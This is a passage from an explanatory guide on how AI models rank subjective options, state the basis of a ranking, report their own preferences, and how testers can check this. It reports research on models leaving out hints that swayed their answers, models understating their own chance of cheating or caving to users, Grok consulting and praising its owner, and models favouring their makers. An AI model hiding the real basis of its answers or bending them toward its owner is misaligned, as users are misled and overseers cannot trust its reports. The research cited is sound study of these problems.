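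The wording of the principles may matter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is, as in "I am risk-averse", rather than writing rules of the form "Whenever X, I do Y". A description might carry over better to requests that nobody anticipated. However, Gemma improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of training text, and the effect on Qwen was weaker, so principles that worked on one model may not work on the next.

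Principles can also conflict, as "respect the user's taste" and "be candid about quality" do when a user asks whether their favourite film is the best of the year. According to Anthropic, the training signal becomes mixed when written guidance doesn't settle such conflicts, and models resolve them in different ways. Its researchers found many such differences by testing models on requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. For rankings, a developer could train several copies of a model on the same principles and give them the same difficult requests. If one copy puts the user's favourite first and another puts the critics' favourite first, the principles need a rule or an example for that case.

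The high correlation between the three trained models also has a drawback, because assistants' tastes may become even more alike if several companies train on similar principles.

### Keeping a spread of answers

When a model doesn't know the user's taste and has no good reason to ask, it should have some idea of how much people disagree. Ordinary preference training tends to remove this knowledge. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current methods make models produce fewer of the valid answers to a request and match a given spread of answers less closely. They can also make models worse at adapting to information in the request. The paper's training method improves all three and is, to the authors' knowledge, the first to make models match a given spread of answers better than pretraining alone does.

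Keeping the spread of diners' actual preferences would help with the two equally good ramen shops from earlier, because the model would send about half of the visitors to each.

Answers may also vary when they shouldn't. A user who asks twice for the critics' order should get the same list both times. To check for this, testers can repeat a request that fully determines the ranking and another that leaves it open. Only the answers to the open request should vary, and each should appear in proportion to the number of people who prefer it.

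Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that keep a spread too, by giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. For the noodles, the range would run from 2 to 8 for the spicy dish and stay near 7 for the mild one. A reward model couldn't learn this from comparisons of these two dishes alone, because the spicy dish would also win 60% of the time if everybody were nearly indifferent. It needs comparisons with many other dishes to tell whether people are divided or indifferent.

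The researchers tested the idea on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers compared answers by the low end of their ranges, the best version made this mistake for 13% of the prompts, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Applying this to food or films is a proposal, but using the low end of the range would correctly favour the mild noodles for a user whose taste is unknown.

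A model that applied the same rule too widely would make only bland recommendations. It would never rank a divisive dish first, even for users who had said they love it. A tester can check for this by adding "I love very spicy food" to the request and seeing whether the spicy noodles move to the top.

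## How a model can state the basis of its ranking

A user who finds mild noodles at the top of a list can't tell whether the model chose them for this user, for the average diner, or because they were the safe option. A disclosure tells the user which it was. A full one covers four things:

| What the user needs to know | Example for the five ramen shops |
|---|---|
| Whose judgment it is | Yours, as far as the model can predict it |
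| What evidence it rests on | Two remarks about light broth and one about a queue |
| How much people disagree | Critics put D fourth and A first |
| What would change the order | If you want a rich broth tonight, A moves up |

Few people want the full basis for a ranking up front. A model can usually state the parts that matter in one sentence and give the rest if the user asks.

| | Poor | Good |
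|---|---|---|
| A meal | "These are the best ramen shops near you." | "This is the order of diners' ratings on Google Maps, though D has only six reviews." |
| A book | "Start with *The Gambler*, a true masterpiece." | "I put *The Gambler* first because you give up on long books; critics rate *The Brothers Karamazov* higher." |
| An idea | "Tutoring is your strongest idea." | "I counted income, safety and enjoyment equally; if income counts double, the app comes first." |

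Each poor line could introduce a list made on any basis, so the user has nothing to check or correct. In the good line about ramen, the model names the site and admits where the evidence is thin. In the one about Dostoevsky, it repeats the user's own remark so that the user can take it back, perhaps because they only gave up on one long book. The business line may be the most useful, because the user can see how to change the result without asking another question.

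### When a disclosure is clutter

Disclaimers such as "Taste is subjective, so your own ranking may differ" and "opinions vary" are true of any list, however the model made it, so they give the user no information about a particular ranking. If a model adds them to every list, people learn to skip the place where it would disclose the ranking's actual basis.

A model doesn't always need to state the basis of its ranking. Someone who asks what critics think doesn't need to be told that the list follows critics, although they may want to know which critics, and whether the model looked up their views or answered from memory. Stating the basis also adds little when critics, diners and the user's own taste all give the same order, when the user only wants a tie broken, or when the model explained the basis recently.

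In most other cases, a short disclosure takes users little time, since they can read fifteen words in about four seconds. If one user in fifty would otherwise spend twenty minutes queueing for a soup they don't like, the fifty users spend 200 seconds in total reading the disclosure, and one of them saves 1,200 seconds.

### What reasons do to the people who read them

People respond to a reason even when it contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a prototype that recommended meals. One group got real explanations, another got sentences that had the form of an explanation but no information, and a third got no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

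The kind of reason a model gives also affects how accurately people judge a recommendation. For *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Bilgic and Mooney asked people to rate a recommended book after seeing only the explanation, and again after reading more about the book. When the explanation showed how similar readers had rated the book, people's first ratings tended to be too high. Their first ratings were more accurate when the explanation listed keywords that matched their taste, or showed which of their own earlier ratings had led to the recommendation. On this evidence, "light broth, like the one you praised in May" is a better reason than "people like you love D", even if the second sells more ramen.

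Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to follow the system whether it was right or wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people instead agreed with it less often and got more answers right.

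Medical questions have correct answers, unlike the question of what to have for lunch, so we can't infer from these experiments how many people would change their order after reading "critics put A first". But the experiments give no reason to expect users to notice when a stated basis is false, so the model or its developer has to make sure it is true.

### "I have no preferences" and "my favourite is"

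Saying "As an AI, I have no preferences" can easily mislead a user, even though it sounds careful. The user may take it to mean that nothing in the model favours one film over another, which is usually false. Blumer and colleagues found that models lean towards the larger of two numbers even when the numbers are random. The statement may mean only that the model feels nothing when it picks a film, but the user has no way to check that.

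"My favourite is B" misleads in the other direction. It implies that the model has eaten at B and that its answer will be the same next week, but the model may pick A if the user asks again.

"I'd pick B" claims less than either sentence because it reports only the model's current choice. "I usually pick B" would be more informative, but a model can't see its other conversations, so it can say this truthfully only if it has test results from its developer or some knowledge of its own tendencies.

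### Can a model report what drives its choices?

To check a model's account of its preferences, researchers have to know what the preferences really are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by giving models preferences of the researchers' own making. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. The options differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to 100. The character took the option with the higher score:

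score = weight 1 × feature 1 + … + weight 5 × feature 5

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for quiet and −40 for ceiling height, and each feature runs from 0 to 1. A condo with 0.9 for quiet and 0.5 for ceiling height scores 72 − 20 = 52. Another with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so he chooses the first. The models received 50 such choices for each character, but not the weights.

The researchers then gave the models new choices and calculated which weights they were using. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 to 0.87, so the training had worked. The researchers used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they weighed each feature, so the models couldn't work out the answer by looking back at their choices.

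Next, the researchers trained the models to report their weights accurately by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on decisions on behalf of characters who hadn't been in the training at all, where the models relied on preferences they already had. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

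| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the reports on new preferences. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the original models' guesses at the characters' weights had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the actual weights. The trained models' reports were still far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is a correlation of about 0.80.

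The figures for existing preferences are harder to interpret. A model that prefers large condos could report that preference by guessing what most people prefer, without drawing on its own preferences at all. The training to report carried over to these preferences, but they still concerned choices between options with five listed features. A question about listed features also can't reveal an influence that isn't on the list. A model might correctly report how much weight it gave to broth, price and queues, and still have ranked shop B first because the request named it first.

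### Newer evidence for self-report

Not every model that learns a preference can describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on downloadable Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its new preferences, and it did so late in training.

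| | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Two of the smaller models ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices. A user can't notice any of this, because a wrong account of a preference can read as fluently as a right one.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the networks. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same character, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. In each model, they measured which parts of the new training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 is a perfect match. A check like this could one day let people judge whether to believe a report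 without knowing the true answer, but so far it has worked only on this artificial task.

Further training can change a model's preferences and make an accurate report out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this problem may be smaller than it seems. They trained models to say how their answer would change if part of the request were missing. In one task, that part was a hint. In another, the model judged who was in the wrong in a personal story and had to say how its verdict depended on whether the user told the story as their own.

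The training examples described the model's original behaviour, which then drifted during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints and 82% for the stories. This happened only if the training also kept the model's answers close to the original ones. A user could ask the same kind of question about a ranking: "Would you have picked the same poem if I hadn't told you that I wrote the third one?"

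### Evidence against it

Other researchers get much worse results when they ask models about behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict how often they would do things such as cheat on a task or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The study covered nine sets of tests and 12 model versions, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour averaged 0.04, or almost zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every school subject.

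Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but the correlation was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. That can give the right answer where models are alike, but it would fail for a model like Claude Fable 5, which answered "gouda" every time while most others answered "cheddar".

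The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting harmful behaviours at rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A user may therefore get a franker answer by asking what tends to distort AI rankings than by asking what distorted a particular one.

These results don't contradict the Macbeth experiment, where 5,000 examples taught the models specific preferences and the questions named the relevant features. A model's preference for one ramen shop more likely arises as a side effect of training on other things, as with the brands and sauces, and nobody asks the model to weigh features one at a time. So Blandfort and Pawar's result is probably the better guide to how well the model could explain that preference.

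Researchers also dispute whether models' accurate reports involve introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that current evidence doesn't show this, and that two well-known experiments have simpler explanations. In one, models had to detect when researchers had altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that models often reported an alteration when only the wording of the request was odd. They add that the models in the Macbeth experiment may have stored facts about themselves during training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. A user choosing lunch needs the stated basis to be accurate, whether the model introspects or recalls a stored fact.

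### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Most people never ask a model about its tendencies, but they do read the explanation that comes with its answer. Researchers have tested these explanations by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a clue to one of the answers, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the answer in the clue, the clue must have influenced it, and an honest explanation should mention that.

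*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that write out their reasoning before they answer mention a clue they used. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left the clue out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

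Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models with 498 questions. The models disclosed using a clue at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for clues that pointed to an earlier answer, and was 53.9% for clues about what somebody else thought. These figures depend on the grading method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 points apart.

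Even when the reasoning mentions a clue, the answer often doesn't. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the clue in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the clue suggested:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which a model mentioned the clue only in its reasoning ranged from about 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B's answers did not mention the clue in any of 819 cases. Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these influences.

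A word search is a crude measure. Words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear for other reasons, and a professor's opinion can appear in the reasoning without being identified as the basis for the answer. Some of the models would also have chosen the same wrong answer if they had been given no clue. But these problems can hardly explain such a large gap between the reasoning and the answer.

A remembered remark works much like a planted hint. If a note about light broth moves shop D from fourth place to first, the model may praise D's noodles without mentioning the note, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. A user's taste is a helpful hint, and Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged fewer than 2% of helpful hints, compared with 94.6% of harmful ones.

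### Building the disclosure from records

The software around a model can record which review site the model opened, how many reviews it found there and which stored notes it received. A developer can then take a label such as "Google Maps ratings, 2,000 reviews" directly from that record instead of relying on the model's own account of its sources.

A record shows what the model received, which may differ from what it used. The software can test whether the note about light broth mattered by requesting the ranking again without it. If D falls to fourth place, the disclosure should mention the note. If the order stays the same, the statement "I ranked these by your liking for light broth" would be false.

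Rankings vary from one try to the next, so a single comparison isn't enough, but every extra try costs money. For rankings of lunch options, the developer could run the comparison on a sample of requests and use the results to write general rules. It would be reasonable to run the comparison every time for a ranking of business ideas that somebody may spend their savings on.

### Influences a user wouldn't guess

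Comparisons like this work only for influences that someone thinks to test. In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt when he asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. Grok's reasoning began with a statement that it has no personal opinions. Grok then searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

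When Willison asked Grok whom "one" should support rather than whom "you" support, it searched more widely and compared the arguments in a table. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. A tester who asked only about food would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the text that xAI gave Grok before each conversation. He guessed that the model had inferred whose views to follow. xAI gave a similar explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes in a later post. The company said Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but, as a product of xAI, should find out what xAI or Musk had said. Claiming to have no preferences thus led Grok to adopt its owner's. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent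 analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

That instruction can stop a search, but it can't remove a leaning the model already has. In November 2025, Grok repeatedly ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*, it picked Musk over Peyton Manning in an American football draft and over Mike Tyson in a fight. It rated the basketball player LeBron James the better athlete but ranked Musk higher in "holistic fitness" because he works 80 to 100 hours a week.

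Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Some of the questions were probably meant to provoke such answers, and people tend to share the silliest ones. But the question about James seems to have been a plain comparison, and Grok still placed Musk among the ten greatest minds in history after his post. The answers alone don't show whether training, instructions or search results caused the praise.

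The reason Grok gave for Musk's fitness looks like a disclosure, since it includes a criterion and some evidence. A user could test it by describing an unnamed executive with the same working hours and asking Grok whether he is fitter than James. If Grok says no, the working hours weren't the real reason.

AI models favour their makers in at least one respect. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant in his brand study, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. The models didn't favour their makers' other products. Google's models, for example, recommended Google's search engine and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

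This makes a deliberate commercial policy unlikely, at least at Google. A model may name itself because its name appears so often in its training. But either cause has the same effect on a user who asks which assistant to pay for, so the model should say who made it. "I'm made by Anthropic, so you may want a second opinion" is enough, and it is one of the few disclosures a model can always make accurately.

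### Advertising and shopping results

Payment is the hidden influence most users would suspect. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. Its more expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and advertisers can't see users' conversations. As the test expanded, OpenAI repeated that answers "remain independent and unbiased". Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* also quotes OpenAI's promise to label ads as sponsored.

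If OpenAI keeps these promises, a ramen shop can buy an ad beside the ranking but not a place in it. Users can't easily check whether OpenAI does. They could ask the same question on a plan without ads, but the answer might differ only because answers normally vary between tries. Even if an ad doesn't change the ranking, it may lead a user to choose the sponsored shop over the one ranked first.

A company can earn money from purchases made through shopping results without selling places on the list. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it described product results as unsponsored and ranked by relevance. Merchants paid a fee on each purchase, and OpenAI said that products available through the checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, their order depended partly on whether they offered the checkout. This may well be convenient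 for buyers, but few would guess it, so it belongs in the disclosure.

### What EU law requires

European law already requires some companies to explain their rankings, but the rules predate chatbots and fit them awkwardly.

| Rule | Who has to disclose | What they have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2019/2161, ranking parameters | Businesses that let consumers search for products from different sellers, except search engines | The main parameters that determine the ranking, and their relative importance |
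| Directive 2019/2161, paid placement | Any business that shows consumers search results, including search engines | Ads, and payments for a higher place |
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5 | Online search engines | The most significant ranking parameters and their relative importance |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that use recommender systems | The main parameters, and any options users have to change them |

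The rules that apply to a chatbot therefore depend on what kind of service it is. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to society.

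The designation doesn't bring ChatGPT under Article 27, because the article applies to online platforms, which store and publish their users' material, and the Act treats search engines separately. Search engines are also exempt from the directive's duty to explain how they rank products. Only the 2019 regulation and the ban on hidden paid placement still apply to ChatGPT's search function. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so its duty to publish search parameters may not last.

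The rules are less clear when ChatGPT answers from memory. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. OpenAI will also have to include its advertising in the risk assessment and publish a repository of its ads.

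A shopping chatbot that isn't a search engine could fall under the directive's duty to explain product rankings, since that duty covers searches by "phrase or other input". These rules don't cover rankings of baby names or a user's own poems, because no seller is offering them.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act could matter more for personal rankings. It requires very large platforms and search engines that use recommender systems to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. For the ramen shops, this would mean a list that ignores everything the model has inferred about the user's taste. But the Act defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses, so it is uncertain whether a chatbot's answer counts.

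Even where the duties to publish parameters apply, they require only a general description of how a service ranks things. A company could comply with a help page that lists relevance, quality and the user's preferences. A user couldn't learn from that page that D comes first today because of a remark about light broth in August. An accurate page may also be hard to write for a language model, because its developers may not know why it ranks pesto above ketchup.

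## How to test a model's subjective rankings

A developer can test whether a model's rankings have the right basis without knowing why it ranks pesto above ketchup. The simplest test is to ask the model for four rankings of the same items. Suppose a volunteer has rated 30 films. In each of four separate conversations, the tester shows the model the same ten ratings and asks it to rank the other 20 films, changing only the request.

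| Request | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| "Rank these films the way critics would." | A published critics' list |
| "Rank these films by how much I'd enjoy them." | The volunteer's own ratings of the 20 films, which the model hasn't seen |
| "Rank these films by your own preference." | The model's forced-choice ranking |
| "Rank these films." | All three |

The tester should pick the critics' list before running the test, because one of the many such lists may match the model's answer by luck. Nobody could match the volunteer's hidden ratings perfectly. Even MovieLens members' guesses about their own enjoyment correlated at only 0.69 with their later ratings. For the forced-choice ranking, 20 films make 190 pairs, or 380 questions if each pair is asked in both orders. These questions should leave out the volunteer's ratings.

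The test works only if the critics, the volunteer and the model rank the films differently. If the volunteer likes whatever critics like, a model that always gives the critics' order will seem to be predicting the volunteer's taste. A ranking by popularity is a useful extra comparison. If putting the most-watched films first gives a correlation of 0.5 with the volunteer's ratings, a model that also scores 0.5 may have learned nothing from the ten ratings it was given.

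### A ranking that fails

The rank correlations in this example are invented.

| Request | Critics' list | Volunteer's ratings | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' order | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Volunteer's taste | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Model's own preference | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| No basis named | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When the request names a basis, the model's list is closest to the ranking for that basis each time. The model fails when the request names no basis. It introduces its list with "based on your taste", but the list is close to the critics' order and has little to do with the volunteer's taste. With 20 films, a list unrelated to the volunteer's taste would reach a correlation of 0.2 by luck about one time in five.

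The model had enough information to do better, since it reached 0.7 when the volunteer asked for a personal ranking. It didn't use that information here, but wrote that it had. "This is roughly the critics' order" would have been an accurate description. A tester could still object to that default, because the volunteer had supplied some ratings and would be the one watching the films. But this would be a smaller fault, since the volunteer could see what the list was based on and ask for another.

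One list of 20 films isn't enough evidence to fail a model. If the measured correlation is 0.8, the true one could be between about 0.55 and 0.92, and if it is 0.2, between about −0.3 and 0.6. The tester should therefore repeat the test with many volunteers. Replacing a volunteer's ten ratings with those of someone with the opposite taste also helps. If the list hardly changes, the model didn't base it on the volunteer's taste, whatever the correlations are. This check works even if the volunteer agrees with the critics.

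### Scoring disclosures

Disclosures need two scores: how often the model names a basis when it should, and how often the basis it names is the right one. If 200 replies need a disclosure, 150 name a basis, and 120 of those name the right one, the scores are 75% and 80%. The second score isn't enough by itself, because a model could get 100% by naming a basis only once, in an easy case.

A reply that says only "I considered several factors" counts as naming no basis. A reply to "What do critics think?" shouldn't count towards either score, because the question already specifies whose judgment to give. A developer who combines the two scores should penalize a false basis more than a missing one, because users may ask for a missing basis but have no reason to ask about a false one such as "based on your taste".

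The tester should check any other claims in the disclosure separately. If the model mentions two remarks about light broth, the tester should find both in the conversation or the model's stored notes. If the model claims to have loved the soup, the tester can mark the claim false without further testing.

### Catching false passes

A model can pass the four-request test for the wrong reasons. Each of these changes to a request should leave the ranking as it was:

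| Change | False pass it catches |
|---|---|
| List the items in reverse order | The model mostly kept the order in which the tester listed them |
| Reword the request without changing its meaning | The model gives the right ranking for only one wording |
| Repeat the request | The first answer was lucky |
| Add "I love film D" before asking for the model's own view | The model copies the user |
| Change the user's name | The model relies on a stereotype |

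If the user asks for a ranking by their own taste, however, the sentence "I love film D" should move film D up. Testers need both versions, because a model that ignores everything users say about themselves would pass the first and fail the second.

Testers can also change the name attached to an item. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score sets of constraints for a story. When the sets were equally good, models gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had chosen them. A tester could therefore swap the authors' names on a group of poems and see whether the model's ranking changes. This works best with invented names, because a famous author's name is some evidence of a poem's quality.

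Rewording a request for product recommendations changes the answer a great deal. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 12,000 times for product recommendations, with web search on. They compared lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column converts the overlap to lists of five brands.

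| Lists compared | Overlap | Brands in common, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, repeated | 0.50 to 0.61 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Same request to the other company's model | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Reworded, same meaning | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| Reworded, with a different region, language or level of detail | 0.14 | 1.2 |

The best software for a small startup may well differ from the best software in general, so the result in the last row isn't a fault. The third row is more worrying, because "best" and "top" mean the same to most buyers. Letting the models reason for longer changed the overlap by at most 0.05.

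The true effect of rewording may be somewhat smaller. The repeated and reworded requests were different sets, so differences in subject could explain some of the gap. The two judge models that identified the recommended brands often disagreed, which probably lowered every figure in the table. Jack and colleagues, who work for a vendor in this market, think different wordings lead the search to different pages. If so, rewording should matter less when the user names the five shops to rank.

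Repeating a request is easy and can show whether a model's top choice is stable. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) sent six commercial requests six times each, and the top recommendation changed at least once for four of them. The number was also four with web search switched off, so changing search results can't be the only cause. In the two sets of tests that used the ordinary chat interface, the same two requests always gave the same top answer. Stability therefore seems to depend on the subject, so a tester who tries only one could easily get the wrong impression.

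Testers should also use the consumer version of the assistant. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Gemini through both their consumer interfaces and the APIs that developers' programs call. The API lets a researcher fix the model and its settings, but the consumer version adds search and other components that companies don't fully document. An assistant could therefore pass a ranking test through the API but fail it in the app.

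### How many tests are enough?

If a model gives the right answer in a share p of n independent tests, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The true share will be within this margin in about 95% of such experiments. Near 50%, the margins are:

| Independent pairs | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. A model that picks the critics' favourite in 56 of 100 pairs could easily be choosing at random, but one that picks it at the same rate over 400 pairs probably isn't.

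The pairs have to be independent, and repeated questions are not. Suppose a tester asks about 20 pairs 20 times each. That gives 400 answers, but the answers about one pair resemble each other. If the correlation between two answers about the same pair is 0.5, the 400 answers are worth only

400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 38

independent ones, and the margin is ±16 points instead of ±5. The tester would learn much more from 400 different pairs. Pairs that share an item overlap too, so 100 pairs drawn from ten films are worth fewer than 100 pairs drawn from 200.

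When two models answer the same questions, the useful questions for comparing them are the ones only one model gets right. Suppose there are 50 of these in a set of 100, and the first model gets 30 of them right and the second gets the other 20. The first model's score is ten percentage points higher, but 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

### What existing benchmarks teach

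Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, describe the mistakes in the first version of their test, TasteBench. Three experts chose the better item in each of 250 pairs, which covered visual design, branding, books and technical work. The better item was in slot A 95.6% of the time, so a program that always picked A would have scored that much without looking at the items. Filenames also gave the answer away, and a program that looked only for telltale words in them would have scored 91.2%.

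Wu and colleagues randomised the order of each pair before testing five models, so always picking A would no longer help. All five models got every pair right for branding, books and technical work, and 84 to 91% right for visual design. The perfect scores are hard to interpret because the three experts had also agreed on all of those pairs. The researchers' rule is to count such subjects as unmeasured rather than solved. Overall, GPT-5.6 Terra beat Claude Sonnet 5 by one pair.

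A tester can find flaws in a ranking test by trying a few mindless strategies, such as always picking the first item, the longest description or the most famous name. If one of them scores well above chance, a good score on the test doesn't show that a model has good taste.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the similarly named Taste-Bench, which deals with order effects by asking every question in both orders. Taste here means choosing the direction that leads to a better result in software engineering or machine-learning research. The researchers took 502 points from records of AI agents' work where the agent could have gone two ways and the record shows which was better. They hid what happened next and asked 14 models to choose. An answer counts only if it is right in both orders, so guessing scores 25% on average and always picking the same position scores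 0%.

| Model | Right in both orders | Average over the two orders | Right in only one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 65.2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 64.6% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 60.3% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.9% | 64.0% | 20% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.7% | 51.8% | 27% |

The stricter rule changes the models' ranking. GLM-5.2 has a better average than Claude Opus 5, but it more often gets a question right in only one order, so it ranks lower. Grok 4.20 Reasoning scored lowest, at 15.7%, but nearly half of its answers were in a form the researchers couldn't read.

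The 25% baseline can make a score look better than it is. A model that guessed but gave the same answer in both orders would be right in both about half the time, for a score of 50%. Testers should also report the average accuracy over the two orders. Mistral Medium 3.5 was right in both orders 37.7% of the time, well above 25%, but its average was close to what guessing would produce.

The models did worst when only later work could show which direction was better. Their strict scores averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% when someone would first have had to run a check or do further work. Ranking business ideas is difficult for the same reason.

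Pan and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on half of the engineering questions. On those questions, its accuracy in a single order rose from 48.6% to 92.9%. On questions from tasks it hadn't trained on, its average accuracy over both orders rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. The second gain is much smaller, so a developer who trains a model on ramen rankings should test it on shops that weren't in the training data.

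### Testing against published rules

A developer's written rules can also supply the test questions. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to turn the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test requests, which they gave to 16 models from six developers. Judge models then decided whether each reply followed the rule. The researchers argued that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules as judged by the company's own model. By that standard, Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

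These scores don't show which company's models behave best, since each company's models faced different rules and a different judge. The researchers also selected requests that would produce both good and bad replies, so the scores don't show how often the models break rules in ordinary use. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

Judges can also follow a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. Under one OpenAI rule, models should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The rule is partly at fault, and a test like this is a good way to find flawed rules before training on them.

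A tester could use the same method for rankings, by turning a principle into a conversation. To test the principle that a one-off request doesn't establish a lasting preference, the tester could have the user order a mild soup because of a sore throat, then ask for a ranking of soups a month later. The tester should also write a case in which the user says they always want mild soup, so that a model can't pass by ignoring everything it remembers.

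### Who should grade?

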